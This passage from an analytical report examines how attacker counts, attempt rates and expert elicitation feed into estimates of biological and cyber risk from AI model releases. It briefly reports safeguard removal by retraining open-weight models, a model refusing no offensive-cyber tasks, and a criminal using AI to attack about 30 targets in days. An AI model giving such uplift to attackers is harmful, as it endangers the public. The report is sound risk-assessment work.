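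The group ranges hide much of the disagreement. Each one runs from the median of the reviewers' low estimates to the median of their high estimates, so a reviewer with an extreme view barely affects it. For several inputs, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Laboratory success is easier to test than intent, but Righetti found no public study of how well non-experts do this kind of work. Hong and colleagues have since published what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of its kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. In the new trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

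This is inconclusive evidence that those models fell short of Righetti's scenario. Suppose half the participants had AI and the true success rates were 1% without it and 11% with it. On average, about one person would succeed without AI and eight with it, and a trial of this size would detect a significant difference about two times in three. A smaller gain, from 1% to 3%, would almost always go undetected, even though it would triple the number of capable science graduates. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones are now available.

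Even a trial with a clear result would need adjusting before an analyst could use it in the model. Righetti's hypothetical trial lasts three months, and he adds its full ten-point gain to the success rate of every science graduate who attempts an attack. But he estimates that only 32% of attackers last that long. If AI helped only those people, the average gain would be about three points, and graduates' success rate would rise to about 4% instead of 11%. The number of capable graduates would then be about 220,000 instead of 572,000. The average gain could be larger if AI also encouraged people to keep going or helped them succeed sooner.

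### Groups and states outside the model

Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson argue in TIME that AI safety work focuses on lone attackers at the expense of states and terrorist groups. They also object to using pandemic viruses as a stand-in for other weapons. Making explosives, chemical weapons or biological agents that don't spread requires different technical steps, so a model that offers little help with a virus could still help with one of these. They want separate tests for these weapons, which could kill many people without causing a pandemic.

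Righetti says his estimate covers one narrow route to harm and that states and better-resourced groups need separate analysis. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. Estimates from the panel of 12 experts support this reasoning. The panel gave somewhat capable groups a 40–50% chance of success, so AI could multiply their success rate by at most about 2.5. It gave novices a 0–5% chance, which leaves room for at least a twentyfold increase.

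That is a good reason to study lone attackers, but not to leave other attackers out of a release decision. AI could lead groups to attempt more attacks or cause more harm with each one, even if their success rate barely changed. Hersman and Nelson also criticize the balance of safety work as a whole, and stating one study's scope clearly doesn't correct that.

The historical evidence on intent comes largely from groups too. Aum Shinrikyo, Rose Hadshar's one strong case, had more than five members working on its weapons. Treating the 0.15% as the total risk from non-state attackers would leave out organisations like Aum Shinrikyo.

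## Asking experts for counts and attack rates

Righetti's attempt rates are based mostly on judgement, and so is any estimate of how many new attackers an AI model would create. Expert elicitation collects such judgements through a fixed procedure, so readers can see what the specialists thought and how much they disagreed. Researchers have used it, with varying strictness, to forecast attacks with weapons of mass destruction, the risk of epidemics and the harm from AI-assisted hacking. The oldest of these exercises dates from 2005, so some of its forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

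### From a question to a number

Several AI risk studies follow the IDEA protocol, whose letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. The organiser writes a question that has one answer, stating the actor, the place, the period and what counts as an event.
2. Each expert privately gives a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range.
3. The experts see each other's numbers and reasons, and discuss them.
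4. Each expert privately revises their answer.
5. The organiser combines the revised answers mathematically.

The discussion doesn't have to end in agreement. It is there to expose ambiguous wording and to let people share evidence that others lack.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour online version. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of successfully creating malware without AI. They then asked what the chance would be if the group had an AI model that could solve a particular task in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but nothing harder. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. Their average answers were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model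 that could solve the hardest tasks.

Seven of the 20 people invited answered every question. The organisers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question, a mistake that five minutes of discussion per task had not revealed. Since experts can misread a question about a single step of an attack, some of the extreme answers in larger surveys are probably misreadings too, as Righetti suspected.

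The method of combining answers can matter as much as the answers. If three experts put the number of attackers at 10, 20 and 300, the median is 20 and the mean is 110. Multiplying averages causes a less obvious problem, as in this invented case:

| | Actors | Attempts per actor per year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expert B | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Averages, multiplied | 55 | 55 | 3,025 |

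The two experts agree on the number of attacks, but an analyst who averages each column before multiplying will get three times that number. Murray and colleagues avoid this in their cyber models by running simulations, each of which picks one expert at random and takes every factor from that expert's answers.

### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. He received 85 replies and published them in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005). The group included former defence secretaries, diplomats and weapons inspectors, but no serving members of the administration. The questionnaire did not ask for ranges, and respondents did not discuss or revise their answers. Lugar wrote that he did not intend the survey as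 a scientific poll.

In one question, respondents estimated the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years. The average answer was 29.2% and the median was 20%. Other questions covered chemical attacks, biological attacks, radiological attacks (mainly "dirty bombs" that scatter radioactive material), and the number of countries that would acquire nuclear weapons.

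| Forecast | Average answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack within ten years | 29.2% | None |
| Radiological attack within ten years | 40% | No dirty bomb attack |
| Major biological attack within ten years | 32.6% | None |
| Major chemical attack within ten years | 30.5% | Sarin attack near Damascus, 2013 |
| New nuclear states within five years | 1.8 | At most one |
| New nuclear states within ten years | 4.0 | At most one |
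| New nuclear states within 20 years | 7.5 | At most one |

The only possible new nuclear state is North Korea, which tested its first device in 2006 but had already said it had nuclear weapons.

In December 2009, one respondent called the findings pessimistic in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) lists Lugar's survey among the most notorious predictions of its period. However, the absence of a nuclear attack is weak evidence against the experts. Someone who thought in 2005 that 29.2% and 3% were equally likely to be the right figure should still have given the higher figure a 42% chance of being right after ten years without an attack.

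The forecasts of new nuclear states are a better test because they are counts. The experts did well over five years, with 65 of 83 expecting one or two new nuclear states, but badly over 20 years. Of the 63 who answered the 20-year question, only three predicted fewer than two, and almost three-quarters predicted between four and ten. Nearly everyone's forecast was too high, even though the group had great experience and access and was forecasting the subject it knew best.

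When the survey came out, Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal* argued that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable, and that politicians commission such forecasts to raise awareness. Almost four-fifths of the respondents said their own country spent too little on preventing proliferation, and none said it spent too much. That fits Bialik's explanation, but people who sincerely thought the danger was high would give the same answer.

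The averages also hid wide disagreement. Asked about a nuclear attack within five years, 32 of 82 experts gave a probability of 5% or less, while nine gave 50% or more. Those nine account for at least 5.5 points of the 16.4% average. The median, 10%, is much less sensitive to their answers.

Lugar also put the risk of an attack with any of the four types of weapon at up to 70% over ten years. Combining the four averages gives 80% if the risks are independent and 40% if they overlap as much as possible. Lugar noted that the risks were not independent and that no formula could combine them, so the 70% was his reading of the answers, though it became one of the most quoted numbers.

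*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) documents cases in which later writers misreported the survey. One news headline gave the 70% as the chance of a nuclear terrorist act. An academic paper reported the 29.2% as the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the question covered the whole world. A post from a homeland security library reported a 30–40% chance of an attack as a 30–40% *increase* in the chance. Anyone using a published expert estimate in a release decision should first check the question the experts were asked.

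### A survey on epidemics

Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity specialists and 22 forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that an AI model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

These figures include epidemics that people cause by accident, so they aren't attack rates and can't replace Righetti's 0.15%. The two roughly agree, but Righetti worked on the survey and used its answers in his own model, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

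The medians also obscure wide disagreement about attackers. Estimates of how often science graduates would attempt an attack differed by up to a factor of 10,000. People can give similar figures for the overall risk but disagree widely about who would cause it, as Experts A and B did about cyberattacks.

Most of the survey's participants expected that no AI model would reach the virologists' level on the test until after 2030, but SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the specialists' answers imply that the yearly risk was already 1.5%.

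Alternatively, participants who thought the test was five years away may have pictured a much more capable model than o3. When they learned that o3 had passed, they might reasonably have decided that the test was easier than they had thought and lowered the 1.5%. A conditional forecast like this depends on how people imagine the condition being met, and it can go out of date as soon as somebody meets it.

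When asked to assume stronger protections on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the specialists lowered their median estimate to 0.4%. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the protections on the model, so the 0.4% does not apply to open-weight releases.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

In the most detailed exercise to use RAND's levels, Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. One is at OC1 (invoice fraud by email), two are at OC2 (data theft, and the sale of stolen logins), three are at OC3 (flooding websites with traffic, ransomware against small firms, and ransomware against large firms), two are at OC4 (sabotage of small electricity networks, and of large ones) and one is at OC5 (espionage against a weapons maker). Each model multiplies the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance of success and the damage per success.

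For OC3 ransomware against small firms, the baseline without AI is 10 actors (90% interval 1–40), each making 200 attempts a year (75–500). The 10 are groups of about ten people that rent ransomware from a larger gang. Murray and colleagues reached that number by starting with all such affiliates and removing those outside the scenario:

| Who is left | Share kept | Basis | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
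| Affiliates of eight large gangs | | Assumed: 150 each for three gangs, 50 each for five | 700 |
| Groups of about ten people | About a third | Assumed | 200 |
| Groups that attack firms of this size | 40% | Assumed, after reviewing victim data | 80 |
| Groups that both encrypt and steal data | 40% | Published statistic | 32 |
| Groups that break in through a software flaw | 29% | Published survey | 10 |

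The figure of 150 is a guess based on LockBit, which had about 190 affiliates at its peak. The last two shares come from the website Firewall Times and the security company Sophos.

The count in the table could be wrong for two reasons. Murray and colleagues estimate that about 80 gangs were renting out ransomware, but they count the affiliates of only eight. If the other 72 had five affiliates each, the starting number would be 1,060 instead of 700. The last two rows also use shares of attacks as if they were shares of attackers. A group that breaks in through software flaws 29% of the time should count as one actor with fewer relevant attempts, not as 0.29 of an actor.

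The interval of 1–40 comes from setting several of these shares to low or high values together, which tends to make it too wide. But both ends assume 700 affiliates, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about that number. We can't tell from the result which error is larger.

For the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues compared three calculations:

- **Staff time.** An average attempt takes about five days of one person's work, and a group can manage about three a week, or 150 a year.
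- **Past successes.** Police and industry records suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year. With ten people and a 10% success rate, that means 350 attempts.
- **Income.** A group that needs one ransom a month would have to make about 400 attempts, if 10% succeed and 30% of those victims pay.

They settled on 200, giving most weight to staff time. The second calculation looks too high because most of its evidence is for successes per affiliate, and elsewhere in the model an affiliate is a group of ten. Without the multiplication by ten, its result would be 35 instead of 350.

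Multiplying the attempts by the model's 6.4% chance of technical success gives about 13 successful attacks per group per year. That is close to the average in LockBit's seized records, where affiliates who negotiated with any victims negotiated with about 11 a year. The records support the product but not the two numbers behind it, since twenty attempts with a 64% chance of success would also give 13. Which pair is right would matter a lot for a release decision, because AI could raise a 6.4% success rate as much as fifteenfold but a 64% rate by little more than half.

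Best guesses also understate averages when a range is lopsided. Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each range using a standard formula:

**Average = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6**

If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the average number of actors would be 13.5 instead of the best guess of 10, and the average number of attempts per actor would be 229 instead of 200. Multiplying these averages gives about 3,100 attempts a year, compared with 2,000 from the best guesses. The fitted averages are probably higher, because the model treats 1 and 40 as the ends of a 90% interval, which allows values beyond them.

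### What nine experts and one language model estimated

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine took part. The experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Even then, each expert could have to make 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds, because the model has ten factors and the experts had to consider five levels of AI ability for each.

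The experts disagreed widely about quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage per attack, and disagreed more as the assumed AI became more capable. They agreed much more closely on probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. An expert who starts from 70% can go up by at most 30 points, while an estimate of the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit.

Experts who nearly agree on the probability of each step can also disagree substantially about the whole attack, because an attack in this model has nine uncertain technical steps. If one expert's estimate is a tenth lower than another's at every step, their estimates for the whole attack will differ by more than a factor of two.

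In discussion, the experts explained why they disagreed about the number of actors. Some thought AI would bring in few newcomers because the main barrier is getting accepted by a gang, and they pointed out that LockBit had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could use old ransomware code without joining a gang. The first group answered that victims pay only gangs with a reputation. LockBit's $777 entry fee in early 2025 suggests that at least one well-known gang had nearly removed the barrier.

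The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Well-calibrated experts should give wider ranges when their estimates are far from the group's average. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between this distance and the width of the range, which ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a figure for the effect of AI that was only a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

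For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists. On the one scenario that people had also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of actors, the attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the expected harm would be lower by a factor of 37. The actual gap in total risk was smaller but could still exceed tenfold. The true values are unknown, so the gap shows that the simulated experts were more cautious but doesn't show that they were wrong.

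Oddly, the simulated experts' estimates also suggested that AI reduced the risk in two scenarios, including OC5 espionage. The language model's rationale was that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This can lower the average even when the best guess stays the same. For example, replacing a range of 1–40 around a best guess of 10 with a range of 5–15 lowers the average from 13.5 to 10.

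The number of attempts per actor was not the largest driver of the increase in risk in any scenario. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty, so even a perfect count of attackers would leave a wide range of possible harm. For ransomware against small firms, with the AI models of October 2025, the simulated experts' 90% interval was about 4–58 for the number of actors but $8.8 million to $1.75 billion for the yearly damage.

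The first finding deserves less trust. It rests mainly on the language model's prediction that fear of detection and a shortage of infrastructure would stop groups from attacking much more often. The model's most likely estimate rose from 200 attempts a year with no AI to only 250 with an AI that could solve every benchmark task. At 250 a year, a group would need about six weeks to attack 30 targets. The criminal actor in Anthropic's September 2026 report attacked about 30 in four days. That case was unusual, but it shows that these limits don't hold for everyone.

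### How quickly the models aged

Murray and colleagues report results for two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level describes AI in October 2025, when the best models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, which uses real flaws in published software. The "saturated" level describes an AI that can reliably solve all the tasks in both benchmarks.

The step that translates a score into a level is crude. The best model on BountyBench solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks, got 113, and treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105. The model had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

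Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench when it had 30 tries at each task, and stronger models have followed. This score alone does not prove that a model has reached the saturated level, which assumes success on the first try and also requires solving the hardest BountyBench task. But for a release in late 2026, the saturated results are a much better starting point than the "state of the art" ones. They may still be too low, because a benchmark can't measure further improvement once a model has solved it.

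### Can anyone trust the answers?

Averaging removes errors only to the extent that experts make different ones. Specialists in a small field read the same reports and talk to the same people. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, nine experts are worth fewer than two independent ones:

**Equivalent number of independent experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8**

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between their errors. The errors of five personas played by one language model are probably far more correlated than those of the experts. The Lugar respondents' forecasts of new nuclear states show how a large group can make the same mistake.

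Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen, makes experts' answers even more alike. Both the experts who checked the baseline cyber models and Righetti's 11 reviewers saw finished estimates before giving their own views. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that several experts could each build a model from scratch and then compare the models, though this would cost much more.

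The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can score forecasts of very rare events. If one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, about 250 years would have to pass without an epidemic before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1. An expert can therefore be wrong by a factor of five for an entire career without getting any feedback.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues reply that words are even harder to check than numbers. A claim that AI will "significantly" increase cyber damage fits almost any outcome, whereas a predicted tenfold rise is plainly wrong if yearly losses stay flat. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that limits on acceptable risk should be numerical, even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is approaching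 a limit.

This reply is convincing for cybercrime, where losses and victims accumulate every year, but much less so for epidemics. Even an estimate that nobody can score, though, may show what experts disagree about. The cyber experts mainly disagreed about whether a lack of skill or a lack of criminal contacts keeps people out of ransomware, which researchers can study through leaked records and interviews. The usual qualitative statement, that AI "lowers barriers to entry", would have hidden this disagreement.

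That benefit disappears if a survey publishes only the average. When a group of analysts asked Lugar's office for the anonymous individual answers, the office refused on privacy grounds, so outsiders could not check whether the experts who expected few new nuclear states also gave low odds of an attack. Murray and colleagues published their baseline reasoning line by line, so a reader can find the missing 72 gangs. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet, and recommend using them only for comparisons, such as which threats to address first.

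## What uncertain counts can and cannot decide about a release

Every estimate of attacks or harm multiplies several uncertain numbers, so an analyst needs to know how their errors combine. Righetti gives a 90% interval for each of his inputs. These are the ones for laboratory biologists, the group that accounts for most of his current risk:

| Input | 90% interval | Width | Log-width | Squared |
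|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40,000–400,000 | 10-fold | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratory success | 5–50% | 10-fold | 1 | 1 |
| Operational success | 40–100% | 2.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.03–3 | 100-fold | 2 | 4 |

Multiplying the four low ends gives one attempt by a capable biologist in about 42,000 years, and multiplying the four high ends gives more than one every two years. That 25,000-fold range is much too wide, because all four errors would have to be large and point the same way. If the errors are independent and each input is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), the squared log-widths add:

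**Combined log-width = √(1 + 1 + 0.16 + 4) = √6.16 = 2.48**

A log-width of 2.48 means that the top of the range is about 300 times the bottom. Righetti's simulations give a similar spread, with the yearly chance of such an attempt between 0.02% and 6%.

The same sum shows how much it would help to know one input exactly:

| Known exactly | Remaining range |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 300-fold |
| Operational success | 280-fold |
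| Population | 190-fold |
| Laboratory success | 190-fold |
| Attempt rate | 30-fold |
| Everything except the attempt rate | 100-fold |

A perfect count of biologists would barely improve the estimate. A better estimate of the attempt rate would help more, even if it were still rough. Narrowing its range from 100-fold to tenfold would reduce the overall range to 60-fold.

Adding groups can make the total look more certain than it is. Righetti's range for all three of his groups combined is 0.1% to 8%, or 80-fold, which is narrower than the range for biologists alone. The range narrows like this when the groups' errors are independent, because a low value for one group is usually offset by a higher value for another. But an analyst who overestimates how often biologists attack has probably overestimated it for the other groups too. If all three groups were at their low ends, the total would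 be at most 0.03%, and if all were at their high ends, it would be about 9%. The range would again be 300-fold or more.

### Which errors cancel out

If a release triples the chance of success in every capability tier, expected successes also triple, whether there are 1,000 attackers or 100,000, because the totals before and after use the same counts. But the absolute increase depends on the counts. Tripling 0.01 successes a year adds 0.02, while tripling one adds two. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

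Uplift is seldom equal across tiers. When it differs, the overall increase is a weighted average:

**New total ÷ old total = the sum, over all tiers, of (tier's share of current successes × tier's multiplier)**

In Righetti's central estimates, laboratory biologists account for about 76% of current risk, science graduates for 20% and everyone else for 3%. If AI made graduates 11 times as likely to succeed and changed nothing else, total risk would triple. But that result depends on the graduates' attempt rate, whose 90% interval runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million:

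| Graduates' attempts per million per year | Their share of current risk | Total risk multiplies by | Added yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 2.5% | 1.25 | 0.03 percentage points |
| 0.03 | 20% | 3 | 0.3 points |
| 0.3 | 72% | 8 | 3 points |

If Righetti's attempt rates were all wrong by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and total risk would still triple. The relative increase therefore depends on the ratios between the tiers' attempt rates, not on their overall level.

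A developer comparing two safeguards that both reduce graduates' chance of success can rank them without knowing how many graduates would attack. But choosing between a safeguard against individuals and one against organised groups requires an estimate of how many of each would attack.

### When skill, intent and the release are linked

Multiplying the share of people who are capable of an attack by the group's average attempt rate gives the wrong answer when skill and intent are correlated. Suppose one graduate in 100 could carry out an attack, and these graduates try five times as often as the rest. An analyst who applies the whole group's attempt rate to them will underestimate successes almost fivefold. If capable graduates try only a fifth as often as the rest, because they have good careers to lose, the same method overestimates successes about fivefold.

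Righetti's separate attempt rates capture this link across his three groups but not within each one. His reasoning suggests that it also exists within each group, because he argues that someone who expects a 20% chance of success after three months is more likely to start than someone who expects a 1% chance after a year.

The analyst's errors can also be correlated. If the laboratory work is easier than Righetti thinks, more biologists may consider it worth trying, and both of his inputs will be too low. A correlation of 0.5 between those errors would widen the 300-fold range to about 720-fold, while a correlation of −0.5 would narrow it to about 110-fold. Negative correlations arise when the record fixes the total. If analysts know how many victims a ransomware gang had, a higher estimate of its attempts requires a lower estimate of its success rate, but no such record exists for epidemics.

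Attackers may also respond to the release itself. Righetti tested this by changing two of the graduates' inputs. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only their laboratory success, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their attempt rate, to one per million. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000. One attempt per million is above the top of his interval, so this is a demonstration rather than a forecast.

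Expected successes depend heavily on how much more often graduates try when their chance of success rises. If they become 11 times as likely to succeed at each attempt and try twice as often, their expected successes rise 22-fold. If their attempts also rise 11-fold, in proportion to their chance of success, the increase is 121-fold.

### Should limits on release depend on attack rates?

Murray and colleagues favour limits on expected harm. They argue that a model's capabilities are only the source of the risk, and that capability tests don't measure how attackers behave or whom they target. Two capabilities can be harmless separately but dangerous together, and a limit on each would miss this. A developer can also compare estimates of harm across threats to see whether it is focusing on the right one.

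Koessler and colleagues agree in principle. They add that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But they would not let risk estimates settle a decision yet. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which hold intelligence on attackers. A company facing a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. With a 300-fold range, it could pick a number near the bottom, and outsiders could not show that it was wrong.

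Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, and using limits on risk to help set them. A developer can test a model against a capability threshold without estimating how many attackers exist. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends limits specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer. Evaluators can agree on a test score much more easily than on an attempt rate.

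Whoever sets the threshold still has to make assumptions about the counts, because a limit on help for novices makes sense only if enough novices would attack. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict. It could also make them too lax if a threshold is based on novices but organised groups are more likely to attack.

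Test results can be ambiguous too. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that existing methods might soon be unable to rule out the next threshold.

Judging a release by its marginal risk is another way to avoid relying on the counts. If a new model is no more useful to attackers than one they can already download, releasing it adds almost no risk, however many attackers there are. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* gave this approach its best-known form in 2024, but cautioned that its framework was incomplete as a basis for release decisions. The framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks or consider the downsides of not releasing.

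The argument has since moved to what a model's risk should be compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about whether the baseline was a world without modern AI or the riskiest models already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that some companies may weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Koessler and colleagues had already warned that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. A competitor's hosted model is also a poor baseline for an open-weight release, because the competitor can still close accounts or withdraw the model.

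A more basic objection to any estimate of attack probabilities is that terrorists watch their opponents' defences and adapt. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the government's assessment of bioterrorism risk for treating terrorists' choices as fixed probabilities. Gerald Brown and Tony Cox argued in 2011 that even well-calibrated experts can get the probabilities wrong, because attackers act on information that the experts don't have. They recommended choosing measures that would work under many probabilities.

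This objection is serious for a model release because attackers can try the model and change their plans. It is strongest for states and organised groups, which can compare many ways of attacking, and weaker for ransomware, where hundreds of affiliates produce totals that analysts can check every year. Righetti cites both works and presents his numbers as a complement to qualitative analysis. The objection is a good reason not to treat a past attempt rate as a prediction for the period after a release, but an analyst can still try a wide range of rates to see whether the decision changes.

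### What developers relied on in 2025 and 2026

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a single kind of adversary, with technical expertise and at least $1 million of computing, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch.

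OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions OpenAI asked. The first was whether such an adversary could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach High, and on most biology tests another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

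The study gives neither a number of attackers nor an attempt rate. This hardly matters for the removal of safeguards, because one team can publish a modified copy for everyone. If 100 teams could remove the safeguards and each independently had a 5% chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one would is over 99%. The number of people who would then use the copy in an attack still matters, and it can't be estimated just by assuming a skilled adversary.

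OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold in biology, and the retrained gpt-oss matched o3 on average across four tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. But o3 had also met the condition under which the Forecasting Research Institute's specialists expected the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic to rise fivefold. A developer who used this forecast without adjusting it would have had more reason to hesitate about releasing a model at this level than one who used OpenAI's threshold.

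GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is a more recent open-weight release. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. These results describe the model's capabilities and refusals, but an analyst would still need attack rates to estimate the level of risk.

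Z.ai has since written a framework for open-weight releases with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. In it, Tse and colleagues make the source of the threat one of four factors in judging risk, alongside the model's capabilities, the setting in which people use it, and society's ability to cope. They also want the capability level that triggers concern in tests to be lower than for hosted models, because the developer can't add controls after release.

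Company frameworks mostly name a type of attacker or a type of harm. Jackson and colleagues collected the cyber thresholds that developers had published by January 2026. Amazon's refers to a moderately skilled actor, Microsoft's to low-skilled and expert actors, and Meta's to outcomes such as widespread fraud. Google's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which can't be calculated without an attack rate. None of the thresholds that Jackson and colleagues quote includes a number of attackers or attempts, and neither do the attacker descriptions that Zhang collected.

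The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks. The estimates can be qualitative, so a developer can follow the Code without stating how many attackers it expects. Explicit numbers come from outside researchers such as Righetti and from Murray and colleagues at SaferAI.

### One release decision across the range

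Suppose a trial finds that a model raises science graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%, as in Righetti's main scenario, and the developer must decide whether to publish the weights. Righetti estimates that AI at this level would add about one percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic (0.1 to 10 points). He values the added harm at about $100 billion a year ($10 billion to $1 trillion). The decision depends on the rule as well as on the estimate:

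| Publish only if | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added yearly chance of an epidemic is below one in a million | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| The added harm is below $200 billion a year | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| The added harm is below the benefits, assumed to be $50 billion a year | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| The model adds little to an equally helpful open model | Publish | Publish | Publish |

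The first rule uses risk limits from other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Even the low end of Righetti's range, one in 1,000, is a thousand times the most lenient limit, so better counts would have to lower that estimate a thousandfold to meet it. Whether an AI release should meet a limit designed for chemical transport or road tunnels is a separate judgement. The limits themselves differ by a factor of 100,000, so people could disagree more about the acceptable risk than about the number of attackers.

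The $200 billion in the second rule is a low reading of "hundreds of billions of dollars", part of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which also covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Righetti concludes that his scenario qualifies. His 12,000 added deaths a year do amount to thousands, but $100 billion is only half of $200 billion. The comparison is also awkward because the definition gives a size of harm, while Righetti uses a yearly average. Every epidemic in his model would qualify by size, since each kills more than 10,000 people, but the definition doesn't specify what probability of such an event is acceptable.

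An analyst who applies the second rule to expected harm has to use the average of the whole range, which can differ a lot from the central estimate. If the added harm is lognormal with a median of $100 billion and Righetti's interval, its average is about $270 billion, because a few very high values raise it. The developer should then withhold the model, although the central estimate alone would have favoured publishing it. Leaving out values above $1 trillion lowers the average to about $170 billion and makes publishing the better choice again, so the decision depends on the highest 5% of the range, for which there is the least evidence.

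Under the third rule, the decision changes within the range only if the benefits are worth between $10 billion and $1 trillion a year. With benefits of $5 billion a year, the developer should withhold the model anywhere in the range, and with benefits of $2 trillion it should publish. The benefits of publishing the weights are uncertain too, and estimating them better may help the developer decide more than further study of the harm would.

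The last rule gives a stable answer because the counts cancel, but it does not protect against a long series of releases that each add a little risk. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering the total risk as well.

### Why better information is worth more before release

A developer that hosts a model can still publish the weights later, but publishing is irreversible. This affects the value of research, as an invented example shows. Suppose publishing would bring $30 billion in benefits, with a 90% chance of causing $10 billion in harm and a 10% chance of causing $200 billion.

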